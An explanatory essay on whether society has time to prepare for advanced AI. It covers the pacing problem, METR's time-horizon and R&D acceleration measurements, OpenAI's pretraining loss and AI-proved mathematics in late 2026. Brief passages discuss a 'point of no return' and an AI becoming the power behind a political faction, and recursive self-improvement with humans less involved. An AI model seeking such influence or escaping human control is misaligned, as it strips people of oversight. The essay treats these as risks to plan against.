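# Is There Time to Prepare for Advanced AI? The Pace of Progress and How People Respond to It

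## The question and the terms it depends on

Advanced AI loosely refers to computer systems that match or outdo skilled people at most intellectual work. Several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are trying to build such systems. Frontier models are the most capable models that exist at a given time. While the companies work on the next ones, legislators draft rules, researchers look for ways to keep the systems safe and under control, and institutions of every sort try to adjust. Whether there is enough time to prepare depends on how long it will be until AI can do some particular thing and how long it takes to get ready for that.

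In 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to Andrew Ng, a fellow researcher who had likened worrying about superhuman AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell argued in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that the right time to worry depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, he wrote, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could know in advance how long the work would take.

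Three terms make this exact. Available time is the time from now until a named AI capability or event, if nobody deliberately changes the pace. Required time is the time a named preparation, such as a law or a safety method, needs before it works. The margin is what remains:

margin = available time − required time

If preparation takes longer than the time left before a capability arrives, the margin is negative and the preparation comes too late. If a law takes three years and the capability is five years away, the margin is two years. If legislators spend those two years deciding whether to begin, no margin remains, because the capability is then three years away and the law still takes three years. Once work is under way, the time needed to finish the law and the time until the capability arrives shrink together.

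In practice both numbers are guesses, and averages can be misleading. Suppose a capability is equally likely to arrive in one year or in five, and the law takes three. The average margin is zero, but the law comes two years late in half the cases and two years early in the other half. Someone who mainly wants to avoid being late should plan for the capability to arrive in one year.

We can't answer the question until we specify both the event and the preparation. Cryptography provides an example from outside AI. A large quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects today's communications, so organisations have to switch to new methods before anyone builds one. *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (Mosca, 2015) adds that systems meant to keep information confidential for a long time must switch even sooner, because an eavesdropper can copy encrypted files now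 and read them once the machine exists. If a firm needs five years to switch and its files must stay secret for ten, it has to start fifteen years before the machine exists. A firm that takes just as long to switch but only needs its files to stay secret for a week can start almost ten years later.

### What people are counting down to

People arguing about AI "timelines" often mix up different events. In November 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed six that people have in mind, ranging from the first system with a particular ability to the death of every human. Four kinds of event matter for preparation.

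New capabilities usually appear first inside a laboratory. A company can use a new model on its own projects before selling access, and outsiders may learn what it can do only later. Rules that take effect when a model goes on sale don't cover that period. Writers in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, raised this objection to government review of releases, saying that some of the most serious future risks might come from how companies use their models internally.

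Automated AI research is a more specific milestone, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, breaks it into stages. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the Automated Coder stage begins when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company at that stage may still need people to decide which experiments are worth running, a skill that researchers call research taste. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) place the later stage, the superhuman AI researcher, at roughly the point where a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on the best human team in the world working without AI. They also forecast a broader milestone, "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Because the coder and researcher milestones are defined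 by hypothetical choices, a company could pass either one without dismissing anybody, and even people inside the company could disagree about the date.

Effects on the economy or security come after the capabilities that cause them, with a delay that varies. For misuse by outsiders, this delay is called an adaptation buffer, the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes cheap and widely available. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, proposed the idea in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argued that making the most of these buffers is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. In computer security, for example, a company can give defenders early access to a model that finds software flaws, so they can repair them before attackers have the same tool. Writers in Lawfare noted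 a drawback, which is that holding a model back also delays its benefits. The buffer also gives no extra time to prevent harm that starts inside the company, where the capability is already in use.

The fourth event is the point of no return. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo defined it as the day people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, though he added that it would probably be a drawn-out period rather than a literal day. He was arguing against the habit of dating transformative AI by its effect on economic growth. One common definition of transformative AI, which he took from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, was software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable.

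Kokotajlo argued that the point of no return could come years before economic growth speeds up. To accelerate a whole economy, firms must design products, build factories and displace established competitors, and the AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces. Gaining political influence requires much less. A single very capable system that costs a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive for most jobs, but it might still be worth having as the power behind a political faction. He also pointed to European empires, which ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, long before world growth picked up around 1850. He called this a loose analogy and allowed that the point of no return might equally come along with faster growth or years after it. His scenarios show that the order of the two events is open, so economic statistics can't be relied on to give warning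 of the point of no return.

People may also fail to recognise a point of no return when it passes, because it depends on what they could still have done. The terms for it are also ambiguous. Mowshowitz quoted an OpenAI employee, who writes as roon, complaining that some people say humanity will no longer be "in control" when they mean extinction, while others mean a gradual loss of influence. The two groups could give the same date while worrying about very different outcomes.

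### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The worry that preparation takes too long predates the current AI boom. The "pacing problem" is the thesis that technology changes faster than the law and institutions meant to govern it. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) used the term as its subtitle. In it, Gary Marchant, a legal scholar at Arizona State University, argued that the gap was widening because computing and biology were advancing exponentially while legislatures, agencies and courts had become slower to react. People who draft a rule describe the technology in front of them, and by the time the rule applies, the technology no longer fits the description. Checking how well the thesis fits past cases requires dated records of actual laws.

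Other kinds of preparation besides law can fall behind. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, describes separate pacing problems for governance, safety research and technical standards. Participants in the agency's discussions saw safety research lagging behind capabilities. Each of the three has its own required time, so a government could pass a law on schedule but mandate a safety method that nobody has invented yet.

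Most of Marchant's remedies shorten required time, including faster rule-making, clauses that make a law expire so that legislators must review it, and rules that state principles but leave the details open. Tekla Emborg, applying the idea to AI in Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), noted that another option is to slow the technology's development or deployment. She thought that faster oversight was less controversial and more clearly within EU lawmakers' reach, but that it was a mistake to dismiss slowing the technology out of hand.

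Starting early has its own difficulty, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can still control a technology, but they cannot foresee its harmful effects well enough to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote from the book in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. This is the Collingridge dilemma, and it means that required time is not fixed. Waiting for better evidence uses up available time, and it can also increase required time, because firms, workers and customers come to depend on the technology as it is and resist changing it.

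*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, argues from experience that the dilemma is not a law of nature that makes control impossible. A new technology can have familiar dangers. A new engine, for example, still burns fuel and emits pollutants that chemists understand. Civil aviation operators succeeded differently, by building in redundant safeguards and learning from small failures. The article counts "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the harder cases, and general-purpose AI seems to fit that description. Genus and Stirling stress Collingridge's practical advice, which was to keep several options open and to prefer technologies and decisions that people can correct once they find a mistake.

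### How the available time could shrink

Plans usually assume that progress will continue at about its recent pace. The main reason to doubt this for AI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then help more. For example, a model that writes and tests research code lets its developers run more experiments, which lead to a better model sooner. The better model then takes on more of the work, perhaps including the choice of experiments. People can stay involved for much of this process. Mowshowitz grants that no single moment marks its start, but he finds it useful to speak of a point at which it has clearly begun in earnest, with humans less and less involved and further acceleration expected.

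Suppose a capability is four years of research away at today's pace and a law takes three years, which leaves a margin of one year. If AI assistance doubles the pace, the research takes two years and the law comes a year late. If the pace doubles again after the first year, developers will already have done two years' worth of research and will finish the rest in six months. The capability then arrives after a year and a half, when the legislators are on schedule but only halfway through.

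AI progress could still be slowed by a shortage of computing power, and some experiments take a fixed time however clever the experimenter is. AI could also shorten preparation, most plausibly in safety research, where much of the work is the same kind of coding and testing as in AI development. It is harder to see how AI would speed up a public consultation or a vote in parliament. A general speed-up could therefore change the margin, and the effect would differ between kinds of preparation.

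### Forecasts and decisions

Available time, as defined here, assumes that nobody deliberately changes the pace. Careful forecasters make the same assumption. Lifland and colleagues give their dates for the superhuman AI researcher "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and in the same post they call for such a slowdown if the forecast is right. These positions are consistent because the forecast describes what happens if companies carry on, not whether they should.

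Proposals for a slowdown come in two main forms. A pause halts training or development of the most capable models, for a set time or until certain conditions are met. Pacing the frontier means deliberately limiting how fast those models improve, without halting all development. Either would push the event back. Whether the delay helps depends on what happens in the meantime. If safety researchers also stopped work during a one-year pause, for example, the margin would not change.

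Readers still confuse prediction with advice. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario with two endings, one in which the developers race and one in which they slow down. They had to state that they were aiming for accuracy and not recommending anything. They later clarified that 2027 was the year they had thought most likely, and that their medians, the dates by which they gave the event an even chance, were somewhat later. A single date can mean either the most likely year or the median, and the difference matters for planning. By Mowshowitz's test, a plan is bad if it needs more time than there may be, or if it has no fallback in case the event comes late.

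Another approach is backward planning, also called backcasting, which starts from a desired outcome and works back to the steps and time needed to reach it. Planners estimate the time required before they consider the time available.

### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Three measures can show whether the pace of AI progress is changing, which bears on how much time there is to prepare. A time horizon is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A horizon of four hours at 50 percent means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take such a person four hours. A capability index combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score so that researchers can compare models over time. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, so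 lower is better. A base model has learned from a large body of text but has not yet had further training as an assistant. None of these measures directly shows what a model will do to a labour market or a power grid, and past trends in them will continue only if the causes of those trends persist.

The best evidence for required time is dated records of past cases, which show when a law was proposed, passed and first enforced. These records are concrete and hard to dispute, but they reflect the effort people actually made, which may be much less than they could make in an emergency.

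Forecasts put dates on future events, so others can check them afterwards. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* by computing a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means that events are moving as fast as predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. An explicit model also specifies how one quantity is supposed to produce another, so critics can dispute a particular step. For example, the first version of the AI Futures Project's model, as *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes it, used measured time horizons to estimate how much effective computing power an Automated Coder would require. A model with a wrong assumption will still produce a month and a year, so the date's precision does not indicate its accuracy.

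Surveys record what people say they believe, fear or support. They help in judging how a public might respond to urgency, but they are a weak guide to what it will do. Experiments can identify causes by randomly assigning people to different messages or tools and comparing the results. However, they need something stable to measure, and AI is making that harder to find. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had this problem when it studied how much AI speeds up programmers. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) explains that many developers now have AI agents working on several tasks at once, so the time a developer takes to do any one task no longer has a clear meaning.

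## Measurements of how fast AI is improving

AI test scores can rise quickly while the research behind them continues at its usual rate, and both can speed up while offices, hospitals and parliaments carry on much as before. People talk about all of these as if they were a single pace. Most of the figures that alarmed people in 2026 describe test scores, and one of the best known is METR's time horizon.

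### How METR estimates a time horizon

Ordinary benchmarks don't easily yield a long trend line. Models soon ace each new test, and scores on its harder replacement aren't comparable with the old scores, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR avoided this problem by putting easy and hard tasks on a single scale, the time each takes a skilled person.

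METR first collects tasks, mostly in software, that have a clear measure of success. The original study combined three sets of tasks. The easiest set has 66 tasks, each a single step in a software developer's work that takes one to thirty seconds. The hardest, RE-Bench, has AI research problems on which most human experts can make some progress in eight hours. METR then times skilled people on the tasks, or estimates how long they would need. Finally, it runs an AI model on the same tasks and records how often the model succeeds.

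A model will usually manage tasks that take a person a few seconds and fail at those that take long enough. METR fits a smooth curve to the results. If *t* is the time a task takes a person, the curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

METR adjusts *h* and *b* until the curve fits the model's record. The chance of success is one half when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon. The number *b* determines how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer.

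METR also calculates an 80 percent horizon from the same curve, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* calls it the more useful number for deciding how much work to hand over without review. It is always much shorter than the 50 percent horizon. If *h* is four hours and *b* is 1, the model succeeds 80 percent of the time on one-hour tasks.

A model with a twelve-hour horizon may finish a task in minutes rather than work for twelve hours. Nearly all the tasks are software problems with a clear test of success, so the horizon doesn't mean that the model can take over any job that fills a long day.

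### Faster doubling, and tasks that are too easy

In the 2025 paper METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months over six years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates for some well-known models:

| Model | Release | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
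| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon grew tenfold in the 21 months between GPT-4 and o1, doubling about every six months. It then grew eighteenfold in the 14 months between o1 and Opus 4.6, doubling about every three and a half months. METR's own trend lines, which use more models, show a similar pattern. METR (2026) first estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 109 days, then revised it to 89 days in January 2026. Over a year, doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3, doubling every 109 days by about 10, and doubling every 89 days by about 17.

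The revision came from a change in the tasks, as METR had raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. On the new set, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The doubling time therefore depends noticeably on the choice of tasks, though it is much shorter than seven months with either set.

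Even the larger set of tasks was too easy for Opus 4.6. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little data for setting the upper end of the estimate, and its confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein, a METR researcher. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in those months was real.

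METR could add harder tasks, but timing an expert on a month-long task takes a month of that expert's work. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 is best read as a rough minimum for what the leading models can now do on tasks of this kind.

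Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Within the same few months, developers let models use more computation on each question and made heavier use of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing well. Epoch couldn't cleanly separate the causes of the speedup.

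The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark, where a single straight line fitted the results best. On this benchmark, a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on this kind of work. If so, some of the acceleration elsewhere is specific to the kinds of tasks developers train for.

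### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Public tests also leave out models that companies have not released. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal records and interviewed about fifteen employees to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR, which took no payment for the work, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The data included results for three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

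The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model has a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, fitted to match the actual scores as closely as possible, so models can be compared even if they took different tests. METR found that since October 2025 the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic would make about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

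Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR was less sure what it implied for broader work.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. This guess has much weaker support than the 1.9 figure, because there was no version of Anthropic working without AI to compare against. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. It also thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Staff told METR that AI was mainly assisting human researchers, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. METR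 saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it got more data.

The size of the acceleration depends on how one analyses the scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's alternative methods gave acceleration factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

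People also disagree about the shape of the trend. Mowshowitz noted that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos, a larger kind of model than Anthropic's earlier ones, and no other change in pace. He thought the internal models ruled that out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos fitted quite well if the slope also rose to 1.63 times its earlier value.

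The time left to prepare depends on whether AI progress jumped once or sped up. Suppose the old pace was 15 points a year and a capability is 60 points further up the index, which puts it four years away. A one-off jump of 15 points brings it one year closer, while doubling the pace brings it two years closer. The difference is larger for more distant capabilities.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance is the main cause of the speedup. A comment by nostalgebraist on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread started in 2024, pointed out that OpenAI's pace had similarly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and coding agents were still too weak to be a plausible cause. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company had sped up once, by about a factor of two, and the frontier had not sped up twice. Perhaps Anthropic simply benefited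 from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did.

That explanation would fit METR's lower figure for all developers, and METR lists an unusually slow early period at Anthropic as one reason it might be overestimating. Catching up would also make further acceleration less likely, because a company can only do it once. Speed-ups caused by AI, by contrast, could lead to further speed-ups. The public evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, and most of the evidence that might settle it is secret.

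Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drove the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. His argument is reasonable, but readers have to take much of the conclusion on trust. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, which might have shown whether safety research was getting its share of the extra resources.

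METR compared its findings with Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 and said the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

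### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Later in November, OpenAI released a record that doesn't depend on benchmark tasks at all. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's base models going back to GPT-3.5. A language model works through text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

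loss = average of −ln(p)

A model that always predicted the right token with certainty would have a loss of zero. OpenAI measures the loss on some of its own code, which it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37 percent, and the model with a loss of 0.76 gave it 47 percent.

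*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, for METR, 2026) fits a line with one bend to OpenAI's pretraining loss figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. The new rate is based on only a few months of models, so the shorter estimate is not a firm basis for planning.

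A sevenfold change in this rate doesn't mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast, and it is compatible with a rough doubling in a capability index. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and points out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. That omission matters a great deal for the earlier years. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over roughly the same period, METR's time horizon went from minutes to hours. OpenAI was improving its models mainly through later training, so the old rate of 0.022 a year badly understates how fast they were getting better.

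Equal drops in loss don't necessarily bring equal gains in ability, either. Even the best possible model couldn't predict every token with certainty, so loss has a floor, but nobody knows how low it is. Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly as models approach that floor, with each small improvement bringing a larger gain in intelligence.

Mowshowitz also passed on a concern about tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one produces longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, and the loss rises unless OpenAI corrects for it. That could hide some of the progress before 2026 and make the later change look more abrupt, but it wouldn't explain the fall during 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the curve's shape might be a measurement artefact, but Mowshowitz doubted this. OpenAI admits it has only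 a small amount of held-out data.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and once it fixed the problems, it could apply the accumulated ideas together and use idle computing power. If gw is right, some of the steep fall comes from catching up, and the rate should drop once the backlog is gone.

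OpenAI's own account is fairly close to this. In a footnote, the company attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and "only in a smaller part to automation". It adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. METR's guess of 80 percent for Anthropic sounds very different, but it concerns another company and another measure. Neither explanation necessarily applies to the whole industry.

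### Whether the research itself is faster

Scores and losses measure a laboratory's output, which can improve because the company bought more computers. So to see whether AI is speeding up research, people have looked for evidence of how much work researchers get done.

Anthropic has reported that its contributors add eight times as much code a day to the company's shared programs as they did before AI. METR's *Notes* gives this figure in a summary of an argument by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher. Kwa (METR, 2026) argued that under standard economic assumptions, the increase implied that individual researchers were more than twice as productive. He also listed ways the figure could mislead. AI may need more than twice as many lines as a person to do the same thing. Researchers may be using it for low-stakes programs they would not otherwise have written, worth perhaps 5 to 20 percent as much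 as normal code. They may also be having AI write software for fun, producing code that contributes nothing to research.

When researchers become more productive, research speeds up by a smaller factor, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa guessed that Anthropic's overall research and development would go twice as fast once its researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. This guess fits a simple rule in which computing power is fixed and the speed of research is proportional to productivity to the power of 0.55.

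The rule offers a rough check on employees' estimates of their own productivity. The Indian Express reports that, in interviews and informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model put themselves, on average, at around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. By the rule, that would make research about four times as fast. METR's estimate that the pace of progress has doubled requires a productivity gain of only three or four times. The rule is crude, but the employees are probably overstating their gains, even if they are sincere.

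A similar gap appeared earlier in the year, when Anthropic employees reported that Mythos made them four times as productive. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed with low confidence in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that the real effect was like having staff who worked about 1.55 times as fast. Such questions are hard because people have to imagine how long today's work would have taken without the tools, including work they would never have started. In May, METR (2026) described surveys as cheap and sometimes the only option, but said that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. Reviewing Anthropic's February risk report the same month, METR (2026) gave its staff survey little weight because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

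Researchers can avoid relying on self-reports by giving an AI a research problem and measuring what it achieves alone. METR did this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each additional 1 percent gain in speed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to speed up an already very fast version. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. After checking the results, METR found that the apparent gains of two older models were random noise.

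AI agents have had even more difficulty with open-ended research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a study in which agents tried to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power. They did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

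These tests are small, and both used models weaker than the ones Anthropic had internally by October. They also conflict less with METR's assessment than they seem to, because Anthropic's staff said that most of the speed-up came from AI assisting people. A model that can't invent a good training method may still write the code for fifty experiments while a person decides which fifty to run. People still limit the pace of this work, because they have to come up with the ideas and notice when a result is wrong. If AI could do that too, research could speed up much more.

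### Why society may change at another speed

A high score can overstate how useful a model is, even in its best subject. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix problems in real software, and a fix passes if it gets through automated tests. METR asked people who maintain the software to review fixes that had passed, and they would have rejected about half, according to the summary in METR's notes. Code that works can still be badly written or break a project's conventions.

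In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam extends the objection to time horizons, using data from OpenAI and Google on how their employees use AI. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80 percent success grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. Real work is messier than a benchmark because it depends on other people and sometimes nobody is sure what the task is. Anthropic, where METR found a doubling, hasn't released comparable data, so Naam can't show whether the same is true there.

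Outside AI laboratories, AI speeds up some stages of a process but not others. Suppose a new medicine takes two years to design and six years to test on patients. If AI makes the design work four times as fast, the total falls from eight years to six and a half, so patients get the medicine only about a fifth sooner.

Faster improvement in benchmark scores shortens the time to prepare for some events more than others. Widespread job losses require employers to reorganise their work, which takes time even after a model is good enough. Only one company needs to build an automated AI researcher and use it internally. The speed of research inside the leading company matters most for that event, and it is the measure outsiders are least able to check.

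## Whether major advances now arrive within days

Outsiders can't inspect an unreleased model, but they can check the mathematics it produces. Between September and December 2026, AI systems settled several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Some of the announcements cited surprisingly short times, such as 88 hours or three days, and people drew large conclusions from them. The forecaster who writes Telling the Future mentioned the first of these results when asking whether humanity was nearing the singularity, a point at which self-improving machines would overturn all the old rules. Common Dreams reported that after AI settled the Riemann hypothesis in November, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence was arriving.

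A figure given in days nearly always measures how long a system ran on a problem. It doesn't include the time since the last announcement, the years people spent building the system, or the time experts need to absorb the answer.

### The record from September to December 2026

Most of these results came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems write out every step of a proof so that a computer can check it. Mathematicians call this formalising a proof.

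On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced the solution to one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for roughly 90 years nobody had known whether a smooth flow must stay smooth. OpenAI's model proved that it need not, because a fluid that starts at rest can speed up without limit in a finite time under a smooth force.

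OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, contained hundreds of results. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, wrote about it in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards for as long as he had known her. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, so computer scientists expect that no fast method for doing so exists. Another result, L = BPL, means that programs with very little memory can solve no more problems with randomness than without it. OpenAI also published algorithms that multiply whole numbers and compute the Fourier transform (which splits a signal into frequencies) in very slightly fewer than n log n steps for an input of size n.

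On 26 October the company Axiom Math published a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and the theorem shows that the known list of them is complete (Axiom, *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, 2026). Mathematicians had already proved the theorem, and Axiom contributed the computer check.

In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), the theorem means that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs.

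The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns a function whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he had proved it with Claude. According to Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #221*, the proof also covers a wider family of functions.

On 4 December OpenAI published a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), its model constructed "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

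| Result | Announced | Time since the row above | System's run | Experts' progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | 8 September | – | 88 hours, then 17 for Lean | Still working through it in late October |
| Unique Games, L = BPL, Fourier transform and others | 6 October | 28 days | About 3 hours of computing per solution, on average | – |
| Finite simple groups (check) | 26 October | 20 days | 24 days | Human proof already existed |
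| Aaronson–Ambainis | Early November | One to two weeks | Solved on third day | Understood in November |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | About two weeks | Six weeks, with a mathematician | Starting to understand it about two weeks later |
| Smooth 4D Poincaré | 4 December | 14 days | – | – |

The six announcements span 87 days, an average of about 17 days apart. Counting more announcements over the same period would shorten the average gap. The Random Archivist, in *The Machines Have Done Their Homework*, records releases of new mathematics by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 23, 24 and 25 November. But these releases came from three companies, so they don't show that any one company got from one advance to the next in a day.

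### Three short runs

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and in August 2026 Anthropic assigned Claude to formalise it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents finished in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean. Mathematicians had expected the job to take years.

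The agents also overestimated how long they would need. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a day-by-day account, records that on the fifth morning the agents' shared plan allotted one to three weeks for the rest of one major step. They completed it that evening. They had estimated that another step, a theorem of Ribet's, would take months, and they finished it by the eleventh day.

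The 11 days cover only the attempt that worked. In earlier attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a Columbia University research group's platform that keeps a map of which theorems depend on which. They could also build on Lean's community library and on a project that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started in 2024. Jan Bergstra, a Dutch computer scientist, had proposed formalising Wiles's proof about twenty years before. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a mathematician with a five-year grant for the same job thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a lot about what formalisation can now do.

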